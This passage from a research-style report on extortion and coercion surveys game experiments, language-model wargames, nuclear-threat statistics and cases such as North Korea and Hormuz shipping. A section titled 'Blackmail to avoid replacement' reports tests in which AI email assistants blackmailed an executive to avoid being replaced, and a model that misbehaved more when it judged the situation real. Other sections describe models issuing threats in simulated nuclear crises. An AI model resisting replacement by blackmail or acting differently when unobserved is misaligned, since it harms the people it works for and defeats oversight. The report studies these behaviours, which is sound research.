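The students also had more reason to resist because they did not know that their opponent was a fixed program. Defecting might teach a human extortioner to ask for less, but it could not change the program's strategy. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, found the opposite ranking when the game was long enough and participants knew that they were playing a computer. People seem to give in more readily when they have had time to learn and cannot hope to change the other side, which is the advantage of commitment that Press and Dyson described.

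### When the higher scorer wins a prize

An extortioner that earns less than a generous player still earns more than its own victim, which is an advantage if rewards depend on rank. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, paired 102 students for 49 rounds of the same game. Mutual cooperation paid each player 30 cents and mutual defection 10 cents. If only one player defected, the defector got 50 cents and the cooperator got nothing. Some pairs played only for these payoffs. In others, a player could win an extra €10 by finishing at least 10 percent ahead of the partner. This bonus was open to one randomly chosen player in some of these pairs and to either player in the rest.

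| | No bonus (15 pairs) | One player eligible (18 pairs) | Both eligible (18 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Rounds of mutual defection | 24% | 46% | 45% |
| Average earnings per round, bonus excluded | 23.1 cents | 18.9 cents | 19.0 cents |

In pairs where only one player could win the bonus, 10 of the 18 eligible players won it. Their partners resisted by defecting, but the extortioners did not relent and became less likely to repay cooperation as the game went on. Excluding the €10 bonus, extortioners earned less than the partners of generous players in pairs where no bonus was offered, but including it, they earned far more.

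The bonus was large for this game. The average player in the bonus pairs earned only about €2 less over 49 rounds than the average player in the other pairs, so a much smaller prize might have had the same effect. Becks and Milinski also identified extortioners partly by whether they finished at least 10 percent ahead, and they acknowledge that the behavior only approximates Press and Dyson's definition. Still, the result agrees with evolutionary models of competition among a few rivals, in which an agent can gain by harming itself if it harms a competitor more. When rewards go to whoever is ahead, extortion may remain profitable even if the target's refusal hurts both sides.

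The students could not leave their partners. Afterwards, they rated whether they would play with the same person again, on a scale from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). Generous players received an average rating of 2.0, while extortioners who alone could win the bonus received 5.1. These extortioners would probably have done worse if the students had been free to choose their partners.

The effect reverses when only one side can choose its partner. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), one player in each group could replace a partner, and 13 of the 29 players with this power became extortioners. Extortioners earned 27.1 cents a round and their partners 16.1, while players who did not extort and their partners each earned 22.1. Extortion was profitable here without a prize, because a partner who resisted risked being replaced.

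D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, likewise found that whether extortion succeeded depended on the rules of the game. Participants tried to extort but succeeded only where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. In the other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

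People may also choose extortioners to represent them. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) let subgroups elect representatives for a game in which the subgroups' combined contributions had to reach a target. Voters favored representatives who contributed less than the others and got them to make up the difference. Of the experiments with people, this one comes closest to the third link, because votes determined which dispositions stayed in the game. However, the representatives' only leverage was to let the subgroups miss the target, which would have hurt their own voters too.

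### Destroying what someone else would take

None of these players could destroy anything another player already had. The power-to-take game allows destruction, but only by the victim. In Bosman and van Winden's *Emotional Hazard in a Power-to-Take Experiment* (2002), both members of a pair first earned money in an individual task. One then claimed a percentage of the other's earnings, and the owner could destroy any part of those earnings before the claimant collected.

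Suppose the owner has 100. If the claimant demands 80 percent, destroying everything costs the owner 20 and the claimant 80. If the claimant demands 20 percent, it costs the owner 80 and the claimant 20. Higher claims therefore make revenge cheaper for the owner. An owner who cared only about money would still never destroy anything, but the participants did, because higher claims aroused stronger negative emotions. The most upset owners destroyed everything they had.

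A claimant who expects larger claims to provoke more destruction should claim less. If claiming 50 percent led the owner to destroy everything one time in ten, and claiming 80 percent did so half the time, the smaller claim would yield 45 percent on average and the larger one 40 percent. Owners' expectations also affected how likely they were to punish, so the same claim may be safer where people expect it.

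The claimant in this game resembles a conqueror more than an extortionist, since the owner can't stop the seizure and can only burn the crop before the army reaches it. The result still matters for threats because it shows that anger can serve as a commitment, sometimes leading people to carry out a destructive act that costs them money and gains them nothing. That makes a refuser easier to believe, and it would do the same for a threatener if being refused angers raiders as much as a greedy claim angers an owner.

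The sums in all these games were small. In the first experiment, a student who defected against the harsher extortioner in every round earned about €5.50 less than by cooperating throughout, and still received a €10 attendance fee. Larger stakes could make people either more or less willing to pay, since they strengthen both the reason to pay and the reason to deter the next demand.

The games were also too short to show some of the effects that matter most over generations. In an hour in a laboratory, a player who refuses threats has no time to build a reputation among future threateners, and an extortioner has no time to run out of victims. Players also could not accumulate wealth from one victim and use it against another.

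### Simulated nuclear crises between language models

Language models can play out conflicts with much higher stakes, though the stakes are imaginary. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer crises between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each of 21 games, which totalled 329 turns, two models led rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both declared an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice.

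Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do X, I will do Y". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27 percent) and held firm or escalated after the rest. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and Claude made 34. Opponents de-escalated at almost the same rate after each model's threats, even though they came to regard many of GPT-5.2's warnings as hollow. We can't tell how many of the 77 de-escalations the threats caused without knowing how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them.

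Using nuclear weapons put even less pressure on opponents than threatening to use them. Opponents de-escalated after 14 percent of tactical nuclear strikes by one count in the paper and 18 percent by the other.

When models de-escalated, they reduced the violence but conceded nothing. Eight of the 30 actions involved giving something up, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them on any turn. The mildest action they chose was to send all forces back to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7 percent of cases.

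The rules gave the players little reason to yield. On each turn the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. Escalation could therefore move the border without the other side's consent, which made conquest fairly easy. The instructions also penalized yielding. In one scenario allies would desert a leader who backed down, and in another defeat meant the end of the regime. A better test of extortion when defenses are strong would fix the border and let one side buy the other's restraint.

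GPT-5.2 also behaved differently depending on whether the scenario had a deadline. Without one, it was restrained, its opponents learned that they could safely push it, and it lost all four games against the other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight games, in some cases by striking opponents that had learned to expect restraint. Payne concludes that a reputation for restraint invites aggression. This resembles what happened to the mice in Maynard Smith and Price's simulation, because an opponent can safely attack an agent that reliably declines to hit back.

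The games also included a version of Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. Actions at the nuclear level carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that made the action more extreme than the model had chosen, and 86 percent of games had at least one accident. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated lesser actions by GPT-5.2.

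Another wargame casts doubt on how general these results are. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put models in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute and let them set their own aims. The models avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told one side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from a game's objectives rather than the models' dispositions. However, they ran each version only a few times, and their models could write any move instead of choosing from a menu, so they can't say which difference mattered.

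If objectives explain the difference, the results reflect the instructions more than the models themselves. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) addresses this by systematically varying the wording of its scenarios, for instance by describing a threat as existential or mentioning a tactical strike. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns of a further problem in open-ended wargames where a language model also acts as referee. The model's language then determines both what a player attempts and what happens as a result, and the rulings themselves can drive escalation. Matlin thinks such games are useful for stress-testing models but should not inform policy without an auditable case for their safety.

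Whether a model gives in to a threat can depend on a few lines of text. In their work on surrogate goals, Oesterheld and colleagues told models that giving in is sometimes rational. They instructed the models never to give in to silly or empty threats, such as a protestor's vow to stop watering some houseplants, and always to give in to highly effective ones. A company that deploys an agent could therefore roughly control whether it gives in by changing its instructions.

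Failed deals can limit the gains from threats between AI models, as they do between people. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), AI agents negotiated over meeting times. The agents gained by making threats, but broken-off talks largely offset those gains.

### Blackmail to avoid replacement

The crisis simulations assign models the role of a rival power. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) instead tested 16 models as email assistants at a fictional company, without telling them to threaten anyone. Each model read company messages showing that an executive who was having an affair was about to replace it with a model that had opposing goals.

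Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent. The rate was 15 percent for GPT-4o and 9 percent for Qwen3-235B. Llama 4 Maverick tried blackmail only after a small addition to the prompt, and then in 12 percent of runs. Models did not try blackmail when they faced neither replacement nor a conflict over goals.

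The researchers deliberately closed off other ways for the model to achieve its goal. The messages implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the chief executive could not be reached, and that any successor would hold the same views. According to Anthropic, models generally preferred ethical means when they were available. The rates therefore measure how often a model chose blackmail over failure, not how often it would choose blackmail in ordinary work.

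In a separate run, the researchers told Claude to judge, before acting, whether it was in a test. It misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real. This is some evidence against the objection that the models were playing a part in an obvious story, although a model's statements about its situation may not reveal what drives its behavior.

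The tests show that destruction can take very little effort, since one email could ruin a career and a marriage, and that some models will threaten it. They do not show whether the threat works, because no real executive had to decide whether to give in. A real executive would have had some reason to doubt the threat, because once deleted, the assistant could no longer send the emails and would gain nothing from them. It would have had to arrange beforehand for them to go out automatically.

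It is also unclear whether this was strictly extortion, because the assistant asked only to keep running, not for payment. Someone who regards deletion as an attack might call the assistant a retaliator, while the company would say it was free to switch off its own software.

When Anthropic published the results, it knew of no such case in real use. The tests covered models from 2025 and earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to how current models behave. The spread between models, from zero to 96 percent under the same prompt, may matter more, because selection needs variation. Selection can also reduce blackmail, if developers withdraw models that threaten customers.

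### Populations in which behavior can spread

A language model's behavior in a staged scenario may differ greatly from what selection would reward among deployed agents. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) contains an example. In an evolutionary model, raising the payoffs strengthens selection, and agents that always defect take over. When researchers raised the payoffs for five language models, the models' pooled behavior became more cooperative. These findings are compatible because the evolutionary model describes competition among rules, and the language models were not under selection.

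A few researchers have added selection to populations of AI agents. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, gave arithmetic problems to populations of 20 agents that differed only in their written instructions. Agents with altered copies of successful agents' instructions replaced those that went bankrupt. The resulting agents were right 94 percent of the time in a market that paid for correct answers, but only 10 percent of the time in one that charged for each token (the unit of text a model processes), where they wrote little.

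The agents had no memory and never learned how the market rewarded them. Selection changed the population without any agent deciding to change, and in the second market it ruined accuracy as a side effect of saving tokens. Threat-making could spread in the same way. A firm that kept the negotiating agents that earned the most money might end up with agents that threaten, even if nobody had asked for threats.

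*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested language models in a game where a group risks a loss unless its members contribute enough. Selection within a single small group favored the model that contributed least, because it did better than its neighbors. At a 90 percent risk of loss, groups selected this way reached the target in 47 percent of games, compared with 76 percent for groups with a randomly chosen model. With at least seven or eight agents, selection favored a different model at moderate and high risk. The low contributor threatened nobody, but it gained from the same kind of relative advantage that makes spite worthwhile when there are few rivals.

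Most other studies of this kind concern cooperation. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models in seven evolutionary tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and collected almost 32,000 decisions. According to Payne's later summary, Google's model exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors, while OpenAI's models cooperated so readily that they did disastrously in hostile populations. After each round, a match had a 10, 25 or 75 percent chance of ending, depending on the tournament, so matches lasted about ten, four or one and a third rounds on average. An extortioner therefore had little time to teach an opponent that giving in is worthwhile.

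In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), unsuccessful users copy the models and general approach of successful ones. Real customers might well choose agents this way. Extortion did badly under this kind of copying in Szolnoki and Perc's network simulations.

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) is a small test of Boyd and Richerson's idea that punishment can stabilize a custom. Agents shared restaurant bills, punished those who broke the rules or failed to punish, and copied more successful strategies. When penalties were larger, the whole population moved to cooperative strategies, as the original model predicts. The researchers tested only a cooperative rule, not one that enforced tribute.

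The agents in these populations dealt with arithmetic problems, shared funds and restaurant bills, but none could demand payment for leaving another's property alone. A few changes to Pilgrim's market would make such demands possible. Agents could hold savings, demand a share of another agent's, and spend a little to destroy the savings of any agent that refused. Altered copies of rich agents would replace bankrupt ones. Experimenters could then vary how reliably an agent can see another's policy before making a demand, and test whether agents whose policy of refusing is visible displace those that pay, as they do in the earlier model of threateners. Language models might behave differently, since they can bargain over the demand, bluff, or warn one another about a threatener.

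## The record of threats between states

Participants in the laboratory games risked a few euros, and nothing real was at stake in the crisis simulations with language models. Governments have threatened each other with far more at stake, and some have owned weapons that come close to creating the world this report considers. A nuclear missile can ruin a city within half an hour, but it can't police the streets or run the factories afterwards. Nuclear weapons therefore meet the argument's first condition, that destruction is cheap relative to its scale, and their history mostly tests the second, whether the targets of threats give in.

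### What nuclear states get for their threats

In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) compared threats by states with nuclear weapons to threats by states without them. They used Sechser's Militarized Compellent Threats data, which covers 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. Several states sometimes made a threat together, so the episodes yield 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs.

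The data included only demands for a material change in the existing situation. The threat could be spoken or implied, for example by moving troops, but demands between states already at war did not count. Sechser and Fuhrmann called a threat successful only if the target voluntarily met every demand and the challenger used no force.

| Comparison | Success rate | Success rate of the comparison group |
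|---|---|---|
| Nuclear challengers, against non-nuclear challengers | 20% | 32% |
| Challengers with a nuclear monopoly over the target, against all others | 16% | 33% |
| Nuclear against non-nuclear challengers, adjusted for other factors | 29% | 41% |
| The same, non-nuclear targets only | 24% | 40% |

After adjustment for conventional strength, the stakes, past conflict between the two states and displays of force, the overall gap in success rates between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers is not statistically significant. Counting warheads instead of just noting whether a state had any did not change the conclusion. Neither did a looser definition of success that allowed partial compliance and up to 99 deaths.

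Only ten of the 49 outcomes for nuclear challengers were successes. If the outcomes were independent, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 11 to 34 percent. They are not fully independent, because three of the successes come from a single 1994 demand by the United States, Britain and France that the Bosnian Serbs withdraw their heavy artillery from Sarajevo. The data can't establish that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, but they make a large advantage hard to believe.

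Sechser and Fuhrmann explain the result partly by what challengers usually want. Many demands concern territory or people, which a nuclear weapon can destroy but not seize. Using one to punish a refusal would also bring sanctions, hostile alliances and further spread of nuclear weapons, and a challenger rarely has enough at stake to accept those consequences. A state defending its own survival might accept them, so Sechser and Fuhrmann think nuclear weapons are useful for deterrence.

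In 1968 the United States failed to compel North Korea to release the captured ship *Pueblo*, and in 1979 it failed to compel Iran to release its embassy staff. Neither target would have lost much by complying. Suppose such a target would have lost 1 unit by complying and 1,000 units in a nuclear attack. By Ellsberg's condition, it should have complied if it thought the chance of an attack was above 0.1 percent. Governments that refused must have thought the chance was lower than that, or cared about something the formula leaves out, such as looking weak to their own people.

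These demands might have succeeded if nuclear states had used what Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance, which deliberately raises the risk that a crisis will escalate out of control. But nuclear challengers made shows of force in 78 percent of cases and non-nuclear ones in 74 percent, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Most leaders would apparently rather lose a dispute than risk a nuclear crisis getting out of control.

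### Why other studies find an advantage

Two well-known studies reached the opposite conclusion. *Winning with the Bomb* (Beardsley and Asal 2009) examined international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that nuclear states were more likely to prevail over non-nuclear ones, and to do so in shorter crises. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) examined only crises between nuclear states and found that the side with more nuclear weapons tended to win. Kroenig later put the advantage at more than ten to one in *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*.

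Both studies drew on the International Crisis Behavior data, built to study how often crises occur and why. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85 percent of the crises in it contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers into the Congo to rescue hostages from rebels, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The data record an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although neither had demanded anything of the other. The data also count military victories as wins. The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 is recorded as the winner, although its threat had failed when Iraq rejected its ultimatum.

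Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, think both camps have been counting the wrong thing. Few threats by nuclear-armed states are nuclear threats. In Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, only 6 of about 50 pairs with a nuclear challenger involved a nuclear threat, and Downes and Glaser put the share at 6 percent in Beardsley and Asal's data and 17 percent in Kroenig's. They searched instead for every case since 1945 in which a state backed a demand for change with an explicit or implied threat to use a nuclear weapon, and they found ten threats.

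| Study | Cases | What counts as success | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beardsley and Asal | 79 pairs of states in 36 crises, at least one of each pair nuclear | Prevailing in the crisis | Nuclear states have an advantage over non-nuclear ones |
| Kroenig | 52 pairs in 20 crises, both sides nuclear | Achieving basic goals | The side with more warheads has an advantage |
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | 242 pairs, with or without nuclear weapons | Full compliance without force | No nuclear advantage |
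| Downes and Glaser | 10 nuclear threats | Compliance plausibly due to the threat | 3 successes |

The findings in the table are mostly compatible. Nuclear states may do well in crises because others hesitate to attack them, or because they tend to have strong armies, and still be unable to win concessions in exchange for not attacking. The two lower rows are more relevant to whether states gain from extortion, because they concern demands.

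Downes and Glaser's three successes are the American warning to Japan after Hiroshima in 1945, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969. In the last case, the Soviet Union wanted China to return to talks about their border. After practice bombing runs achieved nothing, Soviet officials asked other governments how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear facilities, and China went back to the talks. Even in these cases, the states making the threats gained little that resembled tribute. The Soviet Union got a negotiation, and the United States got newly arrived missiles removed from Cuba in return for some concessions of its own.

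Soviet demands that the Western powers leave West Berlin failed in 1958 and 1961, despite dozens of nuclear tests. In October 1969 President Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert, but this failed to get the Soviet Union to press North Vietnam to make peace. He wanted to hide the alert from the American public but not from Moscow, so the measures were too limited to look serious. Soviet leaders also couldn't tell what he was asking for.

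The Suez crisis of 1956 shows how much the totals depend on judgment. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, hinted at rocket attacks on Britain and France, and both withdrew from Egypt. Sechser and Fuhrmann count this as two successes in their data. Downes and Glaser count it as a failure because the threat was a bluff and the two governments very likely withdrew for other reasons, including the American economic pressure described earlier.

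Three successes in ten is close to the rate for compellent threats of all kinds, but the sample is too small to compare rates and may mix unlike situations. Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, distinguish four types of nuclear crisis, each with its own logic, and suggest that this is why some studies find no effect, some a limited effect and others a substantial one. The question matters for policy because advocates of a larger American arsenal argue that the United States must be able to outmatch Russia and China together. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) responds that nuclear superiority has often failed to bring its promised advantages.

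### Concessions that leave no record

Success rates can mislead even when every threat is counted correctly, because they leave out how much each state demanded. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva gives a hypothetical example in which strong states demand 90 percent of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30 percent, and each gets its way half the time. The success rates are identical, but strong states gain 45 percent on average and weak states gain 15 percent. If nuclear weapons lead their owners to demand more, Sechser and Fuhrmann's comparison could miss a real advantage.

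They also tested whether nuclear states make demands that are harder to win, but only 51 percent of nuclear challengers' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 percent of other challengers' demands. Their conclusion also held in a statistical model that jointly estimated whether a threat occurs and whether it succeeds. These tests reduce the concern that nuclear states make demands about harder subjects, but two demands about territory can still differ greatly in the size of the concession demanded.

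Selection can also distort the record because a state that expects a threat may give in before anyone makes it, leaving no crisis to count. Downes and Glaser doubt that this has hidden much nuclear coercion. They argue that a target gains by waiting, since the threat may never come and the target can usually still concede if it does. They also argue that nobody would fear a nuclear attack over a minor issue, so any early concession would have to be large, and they know of no such concession.

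Their argument is persuasive for a single dramatic demand, but less so for a long relationship in which the weaker state makes many small adjustments. Finland declined Marshall Plan aid in 1947 to avoid offending the Soviet Union, and its politicians and newspapers deferred to Moscow for decades. No count of threats includes this deference. Finland is an imperfect example because the Soviet Union might have invaded it as well as bombed it, but similar deference to a state that could destroy but not conquer would be just as hard to detect.

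Other political scientists have argued that acquiring nuclear weapons is enough to bring concessions. Downes and Glaser reply that three of the four cases offered as evidence involve allies rather than adversaries. The fourth is the American decision to recognize Communist China and downgrade relations with Taiwan, which also helped isolate the Soviet Union. Concessions by allies may still matter, since an ally can make them to stop a state from building or using a weapon. But an ally also has its own reasons to help, so it is hard to tell whether it conceded for that purpose or would have helped anyway.

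Russia's war in Ukraine is a recent example of the same difficulty. *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century* (Perkovich, 2026) mentions a 257-page German index of Russian nuclear statements and foreign responses up to June 2023. These statements probably made Western governments slower to send some long-range weapons, which would be a success for deterrence. But they did not persuade Ukraine to hand over the regions Russia claimed in September 2022, and Russian troops left the city of Kherson that November.

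### Seizing territory instead of asking for it

States have gained territory by seizing it far more often than by threatening their neighbors, which is not what one would expect if coercion had replaced conquest. In *By fait accompli, not coercion*, the political scientist Dan Altman counts 112 sudden land grabs between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 publicly declared threats that led to a cession. In 2014, for example, Russia occupied Crimea and gambled that Ukraine would not go to war over it, rather than threatening to attack unless Ukraine gave up the peninsula.

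Altman calls this method the fait accompli, and it shifts the burden of starting a fight to the other state. A state that demands an island has to carry out its threat if the owner refuses. If it lands troops there at night instead, the owner has to decide whether to shoot. The state seizing the island also doesn't have to convince the owner that it would carry out a threat.

A count of events doesn't measure their size. The Sudetenland, which Czechoslovakia gave up under threat of invasion in 1938, had about three million inhabitants, while many land grabs involve a border post or an uninhabited reef. Threats also win things other than land, and the 13 don't include private threats. Still, the imbalance is large enough to rule out the idea that states have found it easier to gain territory by threats than by seizing it.

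This record bears less directly on a world of strong defenses. Land grabs work because most borders have weakly guarded stretches that are easy to seize. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his new book *Taking Territory*, describes 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024. Large conquests have become rarer since 1945, while small, targeted seizures have continued. An aggressor that could no longer seize even small territories might turn to threats because it had no alternative, but Altman's record gives no reason to think those threats would work better than past ones.

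### Bombing people into submission

Air forces are a second test of cheap destruction, because bombers can fly past a defending army and hurt civilians without occupying territory. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape examined more than thirty strategic bombing campaigns, from the First World War to the Gulf War of 1991. He found that punishing civilians rarely made a government concede. Bombing worked better as denial, which means convincing the enemy that its military plan would fail.

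Pape argued that conventional bombs rarely do enough harm. People leave the cities, repair the damage and find substitutes, and they usually direct their anger at the attacker. A government fighting for territory it considers part of the nation will let its people suffer a great deal. Allied bombing killed hundreds of thousands of German civilians, but Germany fought on until armies had overrun it.

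Pape made an exception for nuclear weapons, since they can inflict more harm than any territory is worth. A state with a credible nuclear threat and no fear of a nuclear reply should be able to coerce even a determined opponent. The exception rests more on reasoning than on cases. Pape attributed Japan's surrender to the naval blockade and the Soviet attack in Manchuria, not to the atomic bombs. Downes and Glaser nevertheless count Japan among their three successes, but if Pape is right, the best example of nuclear punishment is a case of denial.

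Pape's finding implies that coercion is harder when conquest is difficult, because denial loses much of its force when the target's defenses hold. But his sample consists of bombing campaigns, which begin only after a threat has failed. It leaves out governments that gave in at the first warning, so the targets it includes are unusually stubborn. His evidence therefore casts more doubt on carrying out punishment than on threatening it.

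### North Korea

North Korea comes closer than any other state to living by threats, and its bargaining since 1994 has brought in money. That year the United States considered bombing its reactor at Yongbyon, which could produce plutonium for weapons. American commanders warned that a war might kill or injure hundreds of thousands of people, partly because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. The two governments instead signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium program. In return it was to receive 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until an international consortium built it two power reactors.

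The consortium never finished the reactors, and the agreement broke down in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006. Within months it agreed to another freeze in exchange for energy aid equivalent to up to a million tons of oil and the release of $25 million from a bank in Macau. That deal also collapsed. In 2012 North Korea agreed to pause testing in exchange for 240,000 tons of food, but this third deal fell apart within weeks, before any food arrived.

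North Korea repeatedly traded the same restraint for concessions, like the blackmailer in the earlier example who keeps the letter. Doing so also reduced what it could get in return. After two failed agreements, American officials had little faith in a third, and at Hanoi in 2019 President Trump refused to lift the main sanctions in exchange for dismantling Yongbyon.

The US Congressional Research Service estimated that American aid to North Korea between 1995 and 2008 totaled about $1.3 billion, slightly more than half of it food. Much of the food was famine relief, so the total overstates what North Korea gained from its threats. South Korea gave more, although partly in the hope of reconciliation. UN sanctions in 2016 and 2017 cut North Korea's exports from about $2.8 billion a year to about $0.2 billion by 2018, according to the South Korean trade agency KOTRA. That annual loss of about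 $2.6 billion was about twice the total American aid from 1995 to 2008.

North Korea also did not usually demand payment for sparing a city. Instead, it sold a halt to its weapons program, while its artillery and later its warheads protected the government. Downes and Glaser classify its nuclear threats of 2013, 2016 and 2017 as deterrent because they aimed to prevent an attack. Cheap destruction seems to have helped mainly by making it too dangerous for others to end the bargaining by force.

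### Attacks on ships

An attacker can disrupt a sea lane without controlling it. It has to hit only a few ships to influence the rest, because each shipowner decides separately whether to take the risk. If a ship and its cargo are worth $100 million and the chance of losing them on one passage is 1 percent, the owner should be willing to spend up to $1 million to avoid the danger.

From November 2023, the Houthis, who control northwestern Yemen, attacked more than 100 merchant ships in and around the Red Sea with missiles, drones and small boats, and demanded that Israel end its war in Gaza. Many shipping lines rerouted their vessels around Africa. Egypt had not started the war, but its income from the Suez Canal fell from about $10 billion in 2023 to about $4 billion in 2024.

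Israel did not stop fighting on the Houthis' terms. The United States bombed Yemen for seven weeks in 2025, then agreed to stop if the Houthis left American ships alone, which mostly returned the two sides to where they were before either had attacked the other. The Houthis may have done better with individual shipowners. A UN panel of experts reported in 2024 that the Houthis were collecting about $180 million a month in fees for safe passage, according to its sources, but it could not verify the figure. Even if the figure is right, the fees would equal only about a third of what Egypt lost in Suez Canal revenue.

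Iran's actions in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 are a larger test. The war began on February 28, when the United States and Israel launched air strikes on Iran, and Iran responded in part by attacking ships. Before the war, the strait carried about a fifth of global crude oil and liquefied natural gas flows, according to MarineLink's *Strait of Hormuz Commodity Vessel Transits at Three-Month Low* (2026). *The Strait of Hormuz's future is unsettled* (Grantham-Philips and Anderson, 2026) reports that 100 to 130 ships had passed through each day without paying. In May Iran set up a Persian Gulf Strait Authority to collect money from ships. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the authority on May 27, accusing it of helping Iran's Revolutionary Guard extort ships, according to the shipping news site gCaptain.

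Three weeks later the United States made substantial concessions. An interim agreement in June let Iran manage the strait while it discussed a permanent arrangement with Oman and six other Gulf states. Iran promised to charge no tolls for 60 days. Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Signals Hormuz Transit Fees* (2026) reports that Iran also obtained relief from American sanctions and claimed victory. International law lets ships pass freely through natural straits, unlike artificial waterways such as the Suez Canal, but neither Iran nor the United States has ratified the relevant treaty (Fortune, 2026).

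The agreement lasted until July, when a series of Iranian attacks on supertankers ended the ceasefire, as gCaptain reported. By August, crude shipments through the Strait of Hormuz were at roughly half their pre-war level. Early that month, Iran said it had agreed with Oman on a proposed route for ships (Najafizada, 2026, *Iran says agreement on Hormuz shipping reached with Oman*). Iran later blacklisted 45 tankers for breaking its rules on passage and threatened any vessel that transferred cargo with them.

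Some shipowners evidently complied with Iran's rules, while others accepted the danger. In November total traffic was still about 65 percent below its pre-war level (Schuler, *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles*, 2026). Most of the ships that did pass used the northern route (Hilotin, *Hormuz shipping 'below normal, but not stalled'*, 2026), which gCaptain describes as controlled by Iran. Yet tanker traffic rose that month even as attacks increased (gCaptain, *Hormuz Tanker Traffic Rises This Month Even as Attacks Increase*, 2026), and the Gulf's oil exports reached more than 80 percent of their pre-war level (gCaptain, *Gulf Oil Exports Edge Down in November*, 2026). A threat loses part of its value as its targets get used to it.

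Iran suffered heavy losses in the same months. The United States blockaded its ports and prepared further economic measures, and by August the war had killed thousands of people, most of them in Iran, according to Fortune (2026). Nobody has shown that any fees Iran collected came close to making up for these losses.

Whether Iran was practicing extortion depends on where the account begins. Iran had come under attack, and closing the strait was at first retaliation. Charging neutral ships to pass is different, because those ships had not attacked anyone. Iran says the charges pay for services such as insurance, but they amount to protection money because shipowners must buy that insurance from the country that is shooting.

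### Satellites and AI projects

Satellites are even more exposed than tankers. In 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometers above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. The radiation it left in the Earth's magnetic field disabled roughly a third of the satellites then in low orbit. More than 10,000 satellites now operate, most of them in low orbit. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which Russia denied.

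A nuclear detonation in orbit would harm every country's satellites, so a state with few satellites would lose less than its rivals. Under Nash's formula, that difference entitles the state to a payment. But the detonation would also hurt neutral states and allies, who would have reason to join in punishing the state responsible. No government has publicly demanded anything in return for refraining from such a detonation, so the case supports only the first step of the argument.

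In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a more deliberate use of such threats. They expect a state to fear that a rival's AI project could give the rival lasting dominance or escape human control. The state could threaten to sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating as far as bombing data centers. If every major power could do this, they argue, none would dare to race ahead. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction.

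Data centers suit this kind of threat because they are large, hard to move and dependent on outside power. The threat is also easier to believe than most, because a state that fears the project would gain by wrecking it even if it had never threatened to. For the same reason, it is not extortion as defined here. It is hard to know how far a rival has got, to agree on what counts as racing ahead, and to prevent the rival from retaliating in kind. A state able to disable its rivals' data centers could also demand money or territory in return for leaving them alone, and the proposal has no obvious way to limit the weapon to its intended use.

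### Whether the practice spreads among states

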